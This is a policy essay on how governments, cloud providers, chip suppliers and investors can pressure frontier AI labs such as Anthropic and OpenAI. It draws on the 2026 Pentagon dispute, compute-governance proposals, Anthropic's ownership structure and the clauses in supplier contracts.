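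A refusal to lend would do much more harm. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that about $213.8 billion of Anthropic's commitments can still be cancelled or depend on unmet conditions, such as a supplier finding financing or a building. One of these suppliers, Nscale, has promised only its "best efforts" to find the money. Anthropic expects to pay all but $4.3 billion of the $213.8 billion after September 2027. Lenders who refused to finance these suppliers could therefore leave Anthropic short of machines in 2028 without dealing with it directly. A general loss of confidence in AI data centres would have the same effect, even if lenders had no objection to anything Anthropic had done.

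Anthropic's foreign investors include sovereign wealth funds from Singapore, Qatar and Abu Dhabi. In a 2025 memo to staff, published by Wired, chief executive Dario Amodei wrote that the prospect of further investment could give Gulf investors some "soft power" over the company. He proposed taking their money but holding firm if they asked for anything in return. The US government also has leverage over these funds, because a federal committee reviews foreign investments for security risks and the president can block a deal or make the investor sell.

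A public listing adds shareholders who can sell at any moment. They would have little say in Anthropic's policies, because the founders and a trust control most of the votes. But a falling share price makes raising money more expensive and employees' shares less valuable, so employees may press for a settlement too. Shareholders can also sue if they think the company hid a risk from them.

*Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors its positions on AI "could subject us to heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". The filing listed possible investigations, selective enforcement, and worse treatment in government contracts and staff visas. It also disclosed an FTC inquiry and the risk that export controls would return. Anthropic added that it expected to keep speaking out on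 AI policy. Companies list nearly every conceivable danger in these documents, so the warning does not show that further retaliation is likely. It does make it harder for shareholders to claim later that they were misled, which may slightly weaken their leverage over the company.

Anthropic wrote that its dispute with the Pentagon could cause "significant reputational harm" even if the company wins in court, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). Customers might delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts.

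### How investors behaved in the Pentagon dispute

The dispute of February and March 2026 was the first real test of whether investors would press a frontier lab to drop a limit that the government opposed. Amodei talked to Jassy and other major investors within days of Hegseth's post. Some investors contacted people they knew in the Trump administration to try to ease the dispute, according to Reuters' *Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight* (2026). They mainly wanted to prevent a ban on all Pentagon contractors using Claude, which threatened Anthropic's sales to businesses.

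Some investors were annoyed with Amodei for antagonising officials. One person briefed on the talks called it "an ego and diplomacy problem". But investors also told Reuters that he would alienate employees and the many customers his stance had attracted if he appeared to give in. Claude was then the most downloaded free app in Apple's store. Investors trying to protect the value of their shares could reasonably disagree about whether conceding would help.

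Some of Anthropic's investors disagreed about its dispute with the Pentagon. Mathews (2026) spoke to six of them for *Anthropic’s investors could be the key to ending its Pentagon standoff*. Jacques Tohme of Amerocap said he disagreed with the company's position. Patrick Hable of 3 Comma Capital thought the dispute would do Anthropic more good than harm, and that Amodei was right either way. Six people are a small sample of roughly 270 investors, and the largest investors' views would matter more.

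The large ones said little in public. One investor told Albergotti that speaking up might make things worse, and another said Anthropic had asked for silence. But a trade group whose members include Amazon, Nvidia and OpenAI wrote to Hegseth expressing concern about the designation. The letter, which did not name Anthropic, let members object without doing so alone.

Investors urged a settlement, but no report describes any of them threatening to sell shares or withhold money unless Anthropic dropped its limits. They had just put $30 billion into the company, so a public threat would have damaged many of their own investments. The result might be different at a lab about to run out of cash.

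### How exposed the other labs are

| Lab | Cloud companies | Chipmakers | Investors and lenders | The government's main way in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Strong hold, especially Microsoft | Strong | Strong | Its own contracts, and its suppliers |
| Google DeepMind | Almost none, since Google owns its data centres | Limited, since Google designs its own chips | Weak | Antitrust cases against Google |
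| Meta | Limited, since it rents only some of its capacity | Strong | Weak | Regulation of its social networks |
| SpaceX's AI business | Almost none, since it owns its data centres | Strong | Moderate | Launch contracts and licences |

OpenAI is the AI lab most exposed to private pressure. In 2025 it had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, close to half of which it paid to Microsoft, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Microsoft also owns a large share of OpenAI. OpenAI has since signed contracts with several other cloud companies, which reduces Microsoft's leverage but adds to OpenAI's bills.

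Google DeepMind and Meta can fund AI from advertising revenue, so outside investors have little leverage over them. But their AI work is exposed to political pressure on their companies' other businesses. An official who wanted DeepMind to change a model could threaten Google's search business, which is worth far more to Google than any one safety policy.

A lab owned by a larger company may also lose a commitment without any outside threat. In February 2025 Google revised its published AI principles, removing a pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, co-wrote the announcement, arguing that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together on national security. There is no public evidence that anyone coerced Google. But a division of Google cannot refuse the company's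 terms the way an independent lab can refuse a customer's.

### Ranking the routes

If a cloud company suspended Anthropic's account at the end of 2026, it would do more damage in less time than any other form of pressure. Anthropic could lose working machines the same day and be unable to serve many of its customers. But a suspension is also one of the least likely forms of pressure, because the cloud company would lose a huge customer and much of the value of its shares, and might have to defend the decision in court.

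The SpaceX lease comes second. If SpaceX ended it, Anthropic would have 90 days, during a shortage, to replace machines that probably cost it close to half of its compute budget. SpaceX could do this lawfully and without giving a reason, and it would probably have other tenants waiting. This makes ending the lease the most usable threat from early 2027 until Anthropic's own long-term capacity arrives.

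Slow delivery or higher prices from the big cloud companies rank third. They take months to do harm, but a cloud company can apply them gradually and blame the shortage. A lender's refusal could eventually deprive Anthropic of even more capacity, but mostly after September 2027, which leaves time to find other funding. Chip rationing is at least as slow and much harder to aim at one lab.

Investors rank last as a source of pressure on Anthropic because it has so much cash. They would rank much higher for OpenAI, perhaps just below cloud companies, because a lab that spends far more than it earns soon has to raise more money from investors.

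## Whether elected governments should hold this leverage

An elected government can claim a better right to pressure an AI lab than a cloud company or investor can, because it acts for the public rather than for shareholders. Many people accept that claim in principle but still object to what American officials did to Anthropic in 2026.

### The argument from democracy

The argument for elected governments holding this leverage is that powerful AI affects everyone, that elected governments, unlike labs, answer to the public, and that a supplier should not decide military policy. If all three premises hold, the government must be able to overrule a lab.

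Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, made the boldest version of the argument in a column that Gruber (2026) quotes at length. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared AI with nuclear weapons. Thompson answered that if a private company had built nuclear weapons and tried to dictate terms to the military, the United States would want to destroy that company. He concluded that unless Anthropic left final decisions about its models to Congress and the president, the government would have to destroy the company or remove Amodei. He summarized the column by calling Anthropic's concerns legitimate but its position intolerable.

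Thompson accepts that current models are nowhere near rivalling the military, so his conclusion depends on a forecast that future ones will. If the forecast is right, the public needs some authority over every lab that might build such a system, including the labs that accepted the Pentagon's terms, which makes it a poor reason to single out the one that refused. Much of the argument also describes what powerful states tend to do, which doesn't show that they are right to do it. Gruber read one passage as a case against rule by corporations, while the journalist Nilay Patel read it as a case for fascism.

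OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, puts more weight on elections. He believes an elected government should rank above unelected companies, according to Semafor's *Sam Altman pledges OpenAI deference to government amid Anthropic rift* (2026). He also said it would be "bad for society" if companies stopped working for the government because they disliked whoever was in charge, as Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Says ‘Government Should Be More Powerful Than Corporations.’ Which Government?* reported. OpenAI was renegotiating its own Pentagon contract that week, so he had an interest in taking this position. Yet he called the treatment of Anthropic "an extremely scary precedent". He also set a limit beyond what the law requires, much like one of Amodei's, by promising that OpenAI would not carry out mass surveillance even if it became legal, because he considers it unconstitutional.

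Altman is right that voters cannot remove him or Amodei. But voters can judge a president only on what they know, and a president in a final term cannot seek re-election. Voters heard about Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's ultimatum because both sides publicised it, but they heard about the NSA's request to pause cryptographic research only through leaks. An export control letter stays private unless someone discloses it.

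The premise about military policy has the widest support. According to Fortune (2026), the Pentagon said it would not let a vendor "insert itself into the chain of command". Rozenshtein (2026) agrees in *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules* that nobody would want Lockheed Martin to sell the military an F-35 and then choose its missions. Amodei replied that his two limits covered broad areas of use, not operational decisions. If Anthropic did tell officials to phone for exceptions, as the Pentagon's negotiator Emil Michael said, the limits would have been harder to separate from operational decisions in practice. But Anthropic could not enforce its limits, so they worked more like a promise from the buyer than a veto for Anthropic.

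Rozenshtein thinks Anthropic is entitled to keep its limits and the Pentagon is entitled to buy from someone else. He asks people who side with Anthropic to imagine a new president in 2029 who wants to drop xAI because it refuses to support asylum processing or civil rights enforcement. Most of them would surely want the president to be free to do that, but they could want this without also wanting the president to stop xAI's other customers from dealing with it.

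Buying elsewhere is harder when the military depends on one model, as it did on Claude in February 2026. Michael later told reporters that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The Pentagon now buys from several labs, which, as a Fudan University analysis points out, weakens any one company's ability to enforce its own usage limits. Buying from several labs also lets the Pentagon get what it wants without punishing any of them.

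### Who decides for the public

Michael called Anthropic's position "undemocratic". He said Congress writes the laws and no company should add its own policies to them, according to Lawfare. By that standard, Hegseth's post was undemocratic too, because no statute authorised his ban on commercial dealings with Anthropic.

Congress has set few rules about what the military may do with AI. Rozenshtein agrees with Amodei that surveillance law has not kept up with AI. He objects more to a defence secretary and a chief executive haggling over such questions in private than to either side's position. Castro (2026), of the Washington think tank ITIF, warned the day before Hegseth's deadline that the reported threats would turn a contract negotiation into coercion. He wanted Congress to set the limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

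Goodwin and Salem (2026) explain in *Can Government of and by API Still Be Government ‘for the People’?* that the public loses safeguards when officials make policy through purchasing. An agency that writes a regulation normally has to publish a draft and consider comments, and it relies on career civil servants. Political appointees can dominate a purchase much more easily, and nobody has to tell the public that a contract has widened what an AI system may do.

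A defender of the executive could answer that the president won an election, that Congress gave him the job of equipping the military, and that when lawmakers are silent, he has a better claim to decide than a company does. This is a good argument for letting the Pentagon set its own terms of purchase, but it doesn't cover penalties that Congress never authorised. Judges disagreed about which of the Pentagon's penalties Congress had authorised.

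### The safety case for keeping chips concentrated

People who fear that AI could cause a catastrophe have their own reason to want governments to hold this leverage. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) explains why compute is easier to govern than a lab's other inputs. Anyone can copy data, algorithms or a finished model, but chips are physical objects. A big training run needs thousands of them, usually in one large data centre, so a government can find them, count them and keep them from particular users. Few companies make the chips, so a government also has few places to watch.

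Sastry and colleagues describe a mechanism that would require a lab planning a large deployment to first submit an audit of its model, and would let its cloud company cut off access if the lab broke the rules. They would rather have regulation govern these decisions than leave them to cloud companies, which profit from approving deployments. An official trying to coerce a lab would use the same mechanism, since in both cases a cloud company withholds computing power because the government wants the lab to behave differently. In 2024 they saw no sign that compute providers were using their position for political ends, but said this might change.

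In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) asks whether governments could still stop dangerous AI development if they decided to. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies catastrophic risks from AI. The plan he examines would ban training runs above a set amount of compute, gather large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, track every new chip, and restrict research that makes training cheaper. Countries would check each other's compliance. The plan focuses on training because a model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a few, and nobody has found a way to prove that a lab has deleted every copy.

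Barnett calls the concentrated chip supply chain a "governance asset" that governments should preserve. He also suggests limiting direct sales of AI chips to small buyers and steering those buyers towards cloud services. This would make chips easier to track but leave labs more dependent on a few cloud companies. A lab trying to protect its safety commitments from a hostile official would instead want more suppliers, more places to run its models, and perhaps some chips of its own.

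The two aims conflict less than they seem to. Barnett's plan requires governments to know where the chips are and to be able to stop a banned training run. Ten large cloud companies with registered data centres would be almost as easy to inspect as three, and a lab that used all ten would be much harder to coerce by threatening one of them. Barnett does not rule out new advanced chip factories either. At a minimum, he wants chipmaking equipment to go only to countries likely to accept inspections. A second large chipmaker in the United States would meet that condition and make labs less dependent on TSMC.

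Other kinds of dispersal would make a lab hard to regulate as well as hard to coerce. A lab could spread its work across many small, unregistered sites, which is becoming more practical with advances in distributed training, where one training run is split between separate data centres. It could also move to a country that refuses inspections. If governments did build the monitoring system, an official who could halt a dangerous training run could also halt a safe one, however many companies owned the machines.

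Compute may also become less useful for control. Barnett cites estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If so, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 3,700 of the same chips in three years at the low rate, and less than one at the high rate. Sastry and colleagues point out that the most capable models would still need huge clusters, so governments could keep regulating the leading labs for longer. But a fixed limit on compute would soon allow dangerous models, which is why Barnett's plan also restricts research.

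Barnett advises governments to preserve their options now, since nobody will know in advance when it will be too late. But in the meantime officials hold the leverage and can use it for other purposes. Much ordinary regulation also does not need this leverage. Barnett accepts that close monitoring of training matters less for rules based on legal liability or on labs reporting their safety results. His strongest point here may concern the labs, which he expects to grow richer and lobby harder against any restraint. If a government could never overrule a lab, reckless labs would benefit as well as careful ones.

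### What officials can do without rules

Officials acted against Anthropic in February 2026 because it kept limits on its model, and in June because they thought its safeguards were too weak. Neither demand was based on a published rule, so other labs could hardly tell what conduct would keep them safe. Fortune (2026) reported that President Trump, in his February post, threatened to use "the Full Power of the Presidency" to make the company comply. A lab facing such a broad threat has more reason to try to predict what officials will want than to study the dangers of its model.

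Discretion also favours companies that please officials. On 26 June, while Anthropic's Fable was still offline, OpenAI limited the early release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request, according to Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026). That may have been a sensible precaution, but refusing would have been risky even if it wasn't. Sastry and colleagues warn that powerful companies may also try to use government control of compute for their own ends. A lab could lobby officials to put pressure on a rival's suppliers, and this would be hard to detect if officials never had to explain their decisions.

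The most serious objection is that this leverage could help people in office escape other checks on their power. Goodwin and Salem recall that a career official's disclosure led to the first impeachment of President Trump, over military aid to Ukraine. If an AI system takes over such officials' work, there may be nobody left to object. A lab can preserve some of that resistance by training the model to refuse certain tasks or by forbidding them in its contracts, but an official who can make the lab drop those limits removes it. *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (O'Keefe 2026) proposes requiring the executive branch to get approval from Congress before using advanced AI in the functions most open to abuse.

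But a lab's refusal is a weak safeguard. Rozenshtein points out that if Anthropic holds firm, the government will buy from another company. Relying on chief executives to protect civil liberties would also make the public depend on their consciences, which is the corporate rule that Gruber fears. The objection therefore supports limiting officials' leverage much more strongly than it supports freeing labs from government control.

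### What it costs the government

A government that pressures a lab may also harm itself. Some of these harms appeared in 2026, while others are only predictions.

The military's reliance on Claude is the best-documented case. The Pentagon reportedly used the model in the Iran war after Trump had ordered agencies to phase it out (Ticong, 2026, *Pentagon Used Anthropic's Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban*). In March, Air Force Times (2026) reported that some military users were delaying Claude's removal and others were preparing to return to it once the dispute ended. One contractor called it the best model and said xAI's Grok often gave inconsistent answers. Users also had to learn a new model's weaknesses. A researcher told Scientific American (*How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*) that people might keep checking for Claude's mistakes while its replacement made different ones.

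Losing Claude seems to have set the Pentagon back only temporarily. By September, Michael said that military users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and found Grok much faster. In October Shyam Sankar, the technology chief of the defence software company Palantir, said that the Pentagon had already replaced Claude with no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Michael led the negotiations with Anthropic and Palantir sells to the Pentagon, so neither man is neutral. An unnamed official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home accomplished as much as four hours on government systems, but blamed restrictions on the government's AI platform, such as being unable to build agents, rather than the models on it.

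The Pentagon has already paid to switch labs once, so it could drop another more cheaply. After Anthropic's refusal, the military saw the risk of relying on one lab, and within about seven months officials said that most of its classified work had moved elsewhere. Labs that fear their own suppliers have the same reason to spread their business across several, but they need far more machines than a buyer of finished models does.

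The claim that coercion drives away talent rests mostly on a thought experiment. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, a former engineer at a frontier lab, imagines the government forcing Anthropic to retrain Claude without its refusals. The lab complies, but its staff work less hard, and three or four senior researchers leave within a month. Nobody else fully understands the systems they ran. Investors get scared, and the government has to rescue the company and ends up controlling a lab that has fallen behind.

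Each step is plausible, since researchers can change jobs easily and much of what they know was never written down. But the events of 2026 don't test the whole sequence, because Anthropic kept its limits and nobody forced it to retrain Claude. The engineer also expects employees to lose some of this power as labs automate their research. A government could then get further by replacing a few executives, without having to worry about a mass departure.

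Predictions about investment have done worse so far. Soon after the designation, Quartz described it as close to a corporate death sentence and argued that investors would start to see American AI companies as politically risky, much as they see Chinese ones. Anthropic was then worth about $380 billion. By the autumn, estimates of Amazon's stake assumed a value of $965 billion. The increase shows that one public attack need not scare investors away from a lab whose sales are growing fast, but it doesn't prove that they ignored the risk. A court had blocked Hegseth's broadest order, and the AI boom may have hidden a discount that would be obvious in a weaker market.

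Other countries may try to reduce their dependence on American AI. Pyzyk (2026), in *The US Is Fighting for Control of AI*, cites a precedent from the early 2000s, when the Bush administration blocked .xxx web addresses for pornography. This gave Russia and China an argument for ending American influence over the internet's address system. Washington still kept control until 2016, so the loss of trust took years to have practical effects. Pyzyk adds that Anthropic and OpenAI could leave the United States, at great expense, though they would probably still depend on American-designed chips.

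The Chicago Policy Review article predicts that unpredictable restrictions will push allies to build their own AI or move closer to China. It adds that they may not get far, because Europe lacks the cheap energy and large cloud companies it would need, and depending on China could be worse. According to the article, European governments will bargain for guaranteed access to American models while they rebuild some capacity at home. If that is right, Washington will lose some goodwill and money over a few abrupt orders but will probably keep its lead.

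### Rules and punishments

The likely consequences are therefore too small or too slow to stop a determined official, so any restraint has to come from limits on the power itself. Sastry and colleagues recommend writing safeguards into law where possible, including public comment on proposed rules, review by judges, protection for whistleblowers and regular public reports. With such limits, a government could still require every lab to pass a safety test and order cloud companies to stop serving any lab that refused. The lab would know the standard in advance and could ask a judge whether it had failed.

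Neither the argument from democracy nor the safety case requires more discretion than that, except perhaps in an emergency. A newly released model might turn out to help people build weapons, and Congress could not pass a law within days, which is a good reason to let officials act first and justify themselves soon afterwards. An emergency order can still identify the danger and the repair that would end it, and lapse unless a judge or Congress extends it. Threatening a lab's unrelated business until it changes a policy serves neither public accountability nor safety, since voters have not approved the demand and the lab may be giving up a safeguard to meet it.

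Published rules would not always protect a cautious lab. Congress could pass a law requiring any company that sells AI to the military to allow every lawful use, including autonomous weapons. The argument from democracy would then count heavily against a lab that wanted to keep selling on its own terms. The lab could challenge the law in court, campaign for its repeal or give up military sales. It would at least know beforehand what it would lose by keeping its commitment, and if that were only the military's business, Anthropic has already shown that a large lab can afford the loss.

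## What a lab can arrange: ownership, suppliers and contracts

A lab can choose its owners, its suppliers and many of its contract terms, though not the laws it works under. These choices help determine whether it has a resilient commitment, meaning one it can keep when a powerful party threatens it for doing so. A commitment is resilient only if the lab's leaders still want to keep it once they know what the lab could lose, and the lab can survive that loss if the threat is carried out.

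To keep its promises, a lab needs leaders who stay willing and enough resources to survive, and it can have one without the other. Google could surely have survived keeping its pledge not to build AI for weapons, but its leaders chose to drop it. A small lab with very determined founders might keep every promise until it ran out of money. Ownership mostly affects whether leaders stay willing, because it determines who they are and whom they have to please, while suppliers, savings and contracts mostly affect whether the lab survives.

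A lab's survival depends on whether its money lasts until it can replace what it lost. Suppose a lab earns $400 million a month, spends $450 million and has $1.8 billion in the bank. If a cloud company that provides half its machines leaves, the lab saves $150 million a month in rent but loses $300 million in revenue. Its monthly shortfall grows from $50 million to $200 million, and its savings last nine months. If new machines take a year to arrive, it fails. With six months' notice, it could order replacements while the old machines were still running. It would have $1.5 billion left when they went and would need $1.2 billion to cover the remaining six months. A contract that requires this notice therefore reduces the cash the lab needs to survive from $2.4 billion to $1.5 billion.

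### Who can make Anthropic change its mind

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a form of company that Delaware law allows to pursue a stated purpose besides profit. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by its conduct, and its stated purpose of developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. This duty gives directors a good defence if shareholders sue over an expensive safety decision, but it doesn't require them to make such a decision. Delaware courts accept almost any balance struck by directors who are informed and have no personal interest in the decision. Only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce the duty, so a member of the public who feared that a model was unsafe could not use it to challenge the company.

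Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a single Class T share, which lets it choose and remove four of the company's seven directors. The trustees choose their own successors. Under the prospectus, they have no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). If a supplier demanded that Anthropic release a model early, the trustees could not refuse for the company. They could only advise the directors or replace the ones they had chosen.

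Even that power can lapse through neglect. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that one of the trust's four board seats was empty in early October 2026, which left three trust directors and three others, and that the charter then in force gave the chief executive the deciding vote in a tie.

Anthropic's seven co-founders hold a different special share, Class F, through a jointly owned company. It carries 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other three directors, however many shares Anthropic sells to the public. If most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote, the share's votes are divided in the same proportions as those of ordinary shareholders. The share disappears once the number of founders at the company has been below three for 90 days, while the trust's share has no expiry date (Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic’s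 dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). After the founders' share disappears, the board will split into three groups with staggered three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, so a hostile investor would need more than one election to replace the board.

When the trust fills one designated board seat, or removes that director without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can object and put the matter to a vote of employees, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026). The trust has only a one-seat majority, so losing control of that seat would end its majority. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and one of its founders, sits on the committee. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

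Investors once had a way to do this too. The trust's designers wrote that a supermajority of stockholders acted as a check on the trustees, and that the required majority would grow over time (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023). Fortune (2026) reported in June that a supermajority of investors could still end the trust. Loops found no such provision in the company's charter and inferred that it must be in the trust's agreement, which was not public at the time. If that vote counts shares the way an ordinary vote does, investors can no longer reach a supermajority without the founders.

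Together these arrangements protect Anthropic very well against pressure from shareholders. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Amazon owned 14.6 percent of the company and Google 13.4 percent after the public offering, and that neither can vote those shares on general matters. Seven companies that make or sell chips, memory or computing capacity, including Nvidia, Microsoft and an arm of TSMC, bought $26 billion of non-voting stock alongside the offering. Even if every ordinary shareholder wanted Anthropic to drop a safety rule, they would have 49.9 percent of the vote, just short of a majority.

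The same arrangements do little against an export order. The letter of 12 June bound Anthropic regardless of who ran it and threatened criminal penalties, so a trustee who wanted to defy it would have needed directors willing to risk prosecution. Ownership matters more afterwards, when officials say what they want in return for lifting the order, because leaders whom shareholders cannot dismiss can bargain for longer.

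Officials might also put pressure on directors through their other jobs. A rule that trustees have no financial interest in the lab does not protect the directors they choose from such pressure. Vas Narasimhan, who sits on the board's safety and risk committee, runs the drug company Novartis, which needs federal approval to sell its medicines in America. Nobody has reported any such pressure, and his directorship may bring the lab useful experience of dealing with regulators.

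### Protection for leaders who give in

Founders who can ignore their shareholders can also abandon a commitment without asking them. *Anthropic goes public* (Vonk 2026) notes that seven founders and five trustees now decide these matters, and that the structure is designed to leave governments as the main outside check. In the letter that accompanies the prospectus, the founders keep the option to move more slowly for the sake of safety, even at a competitive disadvantage, but they don't promise to do so. Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus plays down both the danger of AI and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices to reduce it.

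Anthropic's record supports both the founders and their critics. The founders kept the two military limits when the Pentagon threatened them. But they had already given up most of the others in negotiation, and they have rewritten the company's main safety policy several times. Some of those changes may have been improvements, and a structure that blocked all changes to policy would also keep bad policies in place.

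A lab could make a commitment harder to drop by writing it into its charter and requiring the trust's consent to any change. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in 1960 that a negotiator can gain by giving up the power to concede, as long as the other side knows it. If Anthropic's chief executive could not legally waive a limit on autonomous weapons, threatening him would achieve less, and officials would have to press the trustees as well. But if officials carry out the threat anyway, the damage is the same as before, and the lab can't end it by conceding unless the trustees agree. A charter commitment is much better suited to a narrow limit that the lab expects to want in ten years than to a detailed testing procedure.

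OpenAI has put more of its safety authority in writing than Anthropic has. Its non-profit foundation owns 26 percent of the business and can appoint and remove every director. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes an agreement with California's attorney general that also lets the foundation's safety committee halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. Kevin Frazier, a law professor, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule in Anthropic's prospectus sending such decisions to the board.

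OpenAI's foundation has a weakness that Anthropic's trust was meant to avoid. It owns very valuable shares in the company, and many of its directors also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of non-profit law, said it was "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". OpenAI has tried to limit the overlap. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, serves only on the foundation's board, and Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who joined the foundation's board in September 2026, attends the company's board meetings without a vote. But under OpenAI's framework, the chief executive normally decides whether a model is safe enough to release, so the committee has to step in if it wants to stop a release.

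OpenAI also provides the best evidence of how much power formal control gives under pressure. In November 2023 the non-profit's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Investors objected, nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and Microsoft, which supplied the company's computing power, offered the staff jobs. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left. An independent review found that they had acted because of a breakdown in trust, not over safety. The directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman, but it made almost no difference. Anthropic's trustees would face the same problem if they replaced directors against the wishes of the founders and staff. They would probably find it easier to back leaders who wanted to resist an outsider.

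### Paying for alternatives

Anthropic rents computing capacity from Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX and others, which is more alternatives than most labs can afford. An analyst in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* says this gives it more room for error than a smaller lab has, but adds that a contract for capacity doesn't guarantee a powered and permitted building. A lab also can't count on machines due in 2028 to protect it from a threat in 2027.

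A lab that spreads its work across several clouds needs extra software, has to make minimum payments, and gives up some of the discount it might get by buying everything from one seller. In return, it can refuse an unreasonable demand from any one provider. It is still exposed to trouble at TSMC and to Pentagon pressure on all three big clouds.

A lab can keep its machines out of a cloud company's control by owning them. The usual compromise is to lease a building and fill it with the lab's own chips. Anthropic has a twenty-year lease on roughly 401 megawatts at a Kentucky site, which the developer TeraWulf is due to deliver in 2027 and 2028, according to Cape Fear Advisors. In August 2025 Nvidia's chief executive put the full cost of an AI data centre at $50–60 billion per gigawatt, more than half of it for chips. At that price, building and equipping a site of that size would cost $20–24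 billion. A lab that owns its chips also bears the loss when newer ones make them uncompetitive, and it still needs power from an electricity company, local permits and replacement chips from a chipmaker.

Borrowing to buy chips weakens the protection that comes from owning them. Zinner reports that Broadcom, which supplies equipment to Anthropic, also offers it financing to help pay the rent. The supply contracts set out what happens if Anthropic does not pay. A lab that misses payments because its customers have left could lose the chips to its lenders instead of to a cloud company.

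Cash is the most flexible protection. Anthropic closed its public offering on 20 November, after selling 1.127 billion shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). Zinner reports that the company expects to keep about $117 billion from the offering and the private sale. Together with the $131 billion it held in late October, this would cover about three and a half years of supplier payments at the coming year's rate, even without revenue or further fundraising. The money would actually last less time than that, because Anthropic also has to pay its staff and its commitments will grow. To raise the new money, it sold roughly 8 percent of the company, and it now has to report every quarter to shareholders who expect a return.

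Part of the money also removed a source of leverage. Google and AMD had already promised Anthropic financing that depended on milestones or other conditions. They paid $12.5 billion of it in November by buying shares, so neither company can now withhold that sum, although each may still provide more under the old terms.

Even with its reserves, Anthropic could not buy machines if nobody had any to spare, and customers who lost a service for three months might not return. A lab can limit the loss by keeping older and smaller models in service, as Anthropic did during the June suspension. Smaller models also need fewer chips, so they are easier to keep running after a supplier leaves.

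Computing capacity abroad can help a lab when power is short in America or its cloud company has no machines left at home, but it offers little protection against the US government. An American cloud company's data centre in Ireland still belongs to an American company, and its chips probably came under American export rules. Moving a controlled model's weights there would itself be an export, so a lab that tried to escape a suspension this way could commit the offence that the order was meant to prevent. The lab would also have to pay to run and secure another site, and the host government could make demands of its own.

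### Better terms with suppliers

A supplier's contract determines how quickly it can leave and what it has to prove. Under Amazon's standard agreement, which applies if a customer doesn't negotiate, Amazon can close an account at once when a government body asks, or end the contract for any reason with 30 days' notice. It is not liable for failures caused by government orders. Its liability for anything else is normally capped at what the customer paid for the service concerned over the last twelve months, and excludes lost profits.

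Such terms did little to protect Parler, a social network popular with the American right. Amazon suspended it in January 2021, about a day after giving notice, because of violent posts around the attack on the Capitol. Parler argued that Amazon had to allow 30 days to fix a breach, but a federal judge refused to order Amazon to restore the service, citing other clauses that allowed immediate suspension. Parler stayed offline for about a month. The government didn't order the suspension, so the case mainly shows that a cloud company with broad grounds for suspension can act faster than a court.

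A lab as large as Anthropic can bargain for better terms, and the obvious first one is longer notice. The 90 days in the SpaceX lease leave Anthropic very little time to find other machines. SpaceX would want payment for a longer notice period, because it would lose the chance to rent the machines to someone else at a higher price. Suppose there is a one-in-four chance that rents rise by 20 percent. On a lease of $3.1 billion a month, nine extra months of notice would cost SpaceX $5.6 billion if rents rose, so the expected cost is $1.4 billion. That is less than 4 percent of a year's rent, which looks cheap for a lab that would need the extra months. But SpaceX may have reasons besides money to want to be able to end the lease quickly, since its owner also runs a competing lab.

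Narrower grounds for termination are a smaller concession for the supplier and may matter more in a political dispute. A lab could ask the supplier to remove government "requests" from the grounds, leaving only binding orders that name their legal authority. Under such a clause, a cloud company could not have cited Hegseth's social media post as a reason to drop Anthropic, because no statute authorised the ban it announced. If officials phoned, the cloud company could also point to the clause and say that it was willing to help but its lawyers needed to see an order.

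The inequality for when a third party gives in explains why damages matter here. If breaking the contract without a valid order costs a supplier D, it drops the lab only when

p × G > M + D.

Suppose the supplier earns 1 from the lab and has a 30 percent chance of being punished for staying, which would lose it 10. Its expected loss from punishment is 3, or 2 after subtracting what it earns, so it will leave unless the damages it would owe the lab for leaving (D) are more than 2. A contract that caps damages too low would fail as the European blocking statute did.

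American law limits how far any such clause can protect a lab against an actual government order. The Uniform Commercial Code, which governs sales of goods in nearly every state, excuses a seller that complies in good faith with a government order "whether or not it later proves to be invalid". Cloud computing is mostly a service, but courts apply a similar rule to contracts the Code doesn't cover. The Defense Production Act goes further and protects companies from damages for obeying orders under it, even if a court later strikes those orders down. A supplier that obeys an order may therefore owe the lab nothing, even if the lab later sues.

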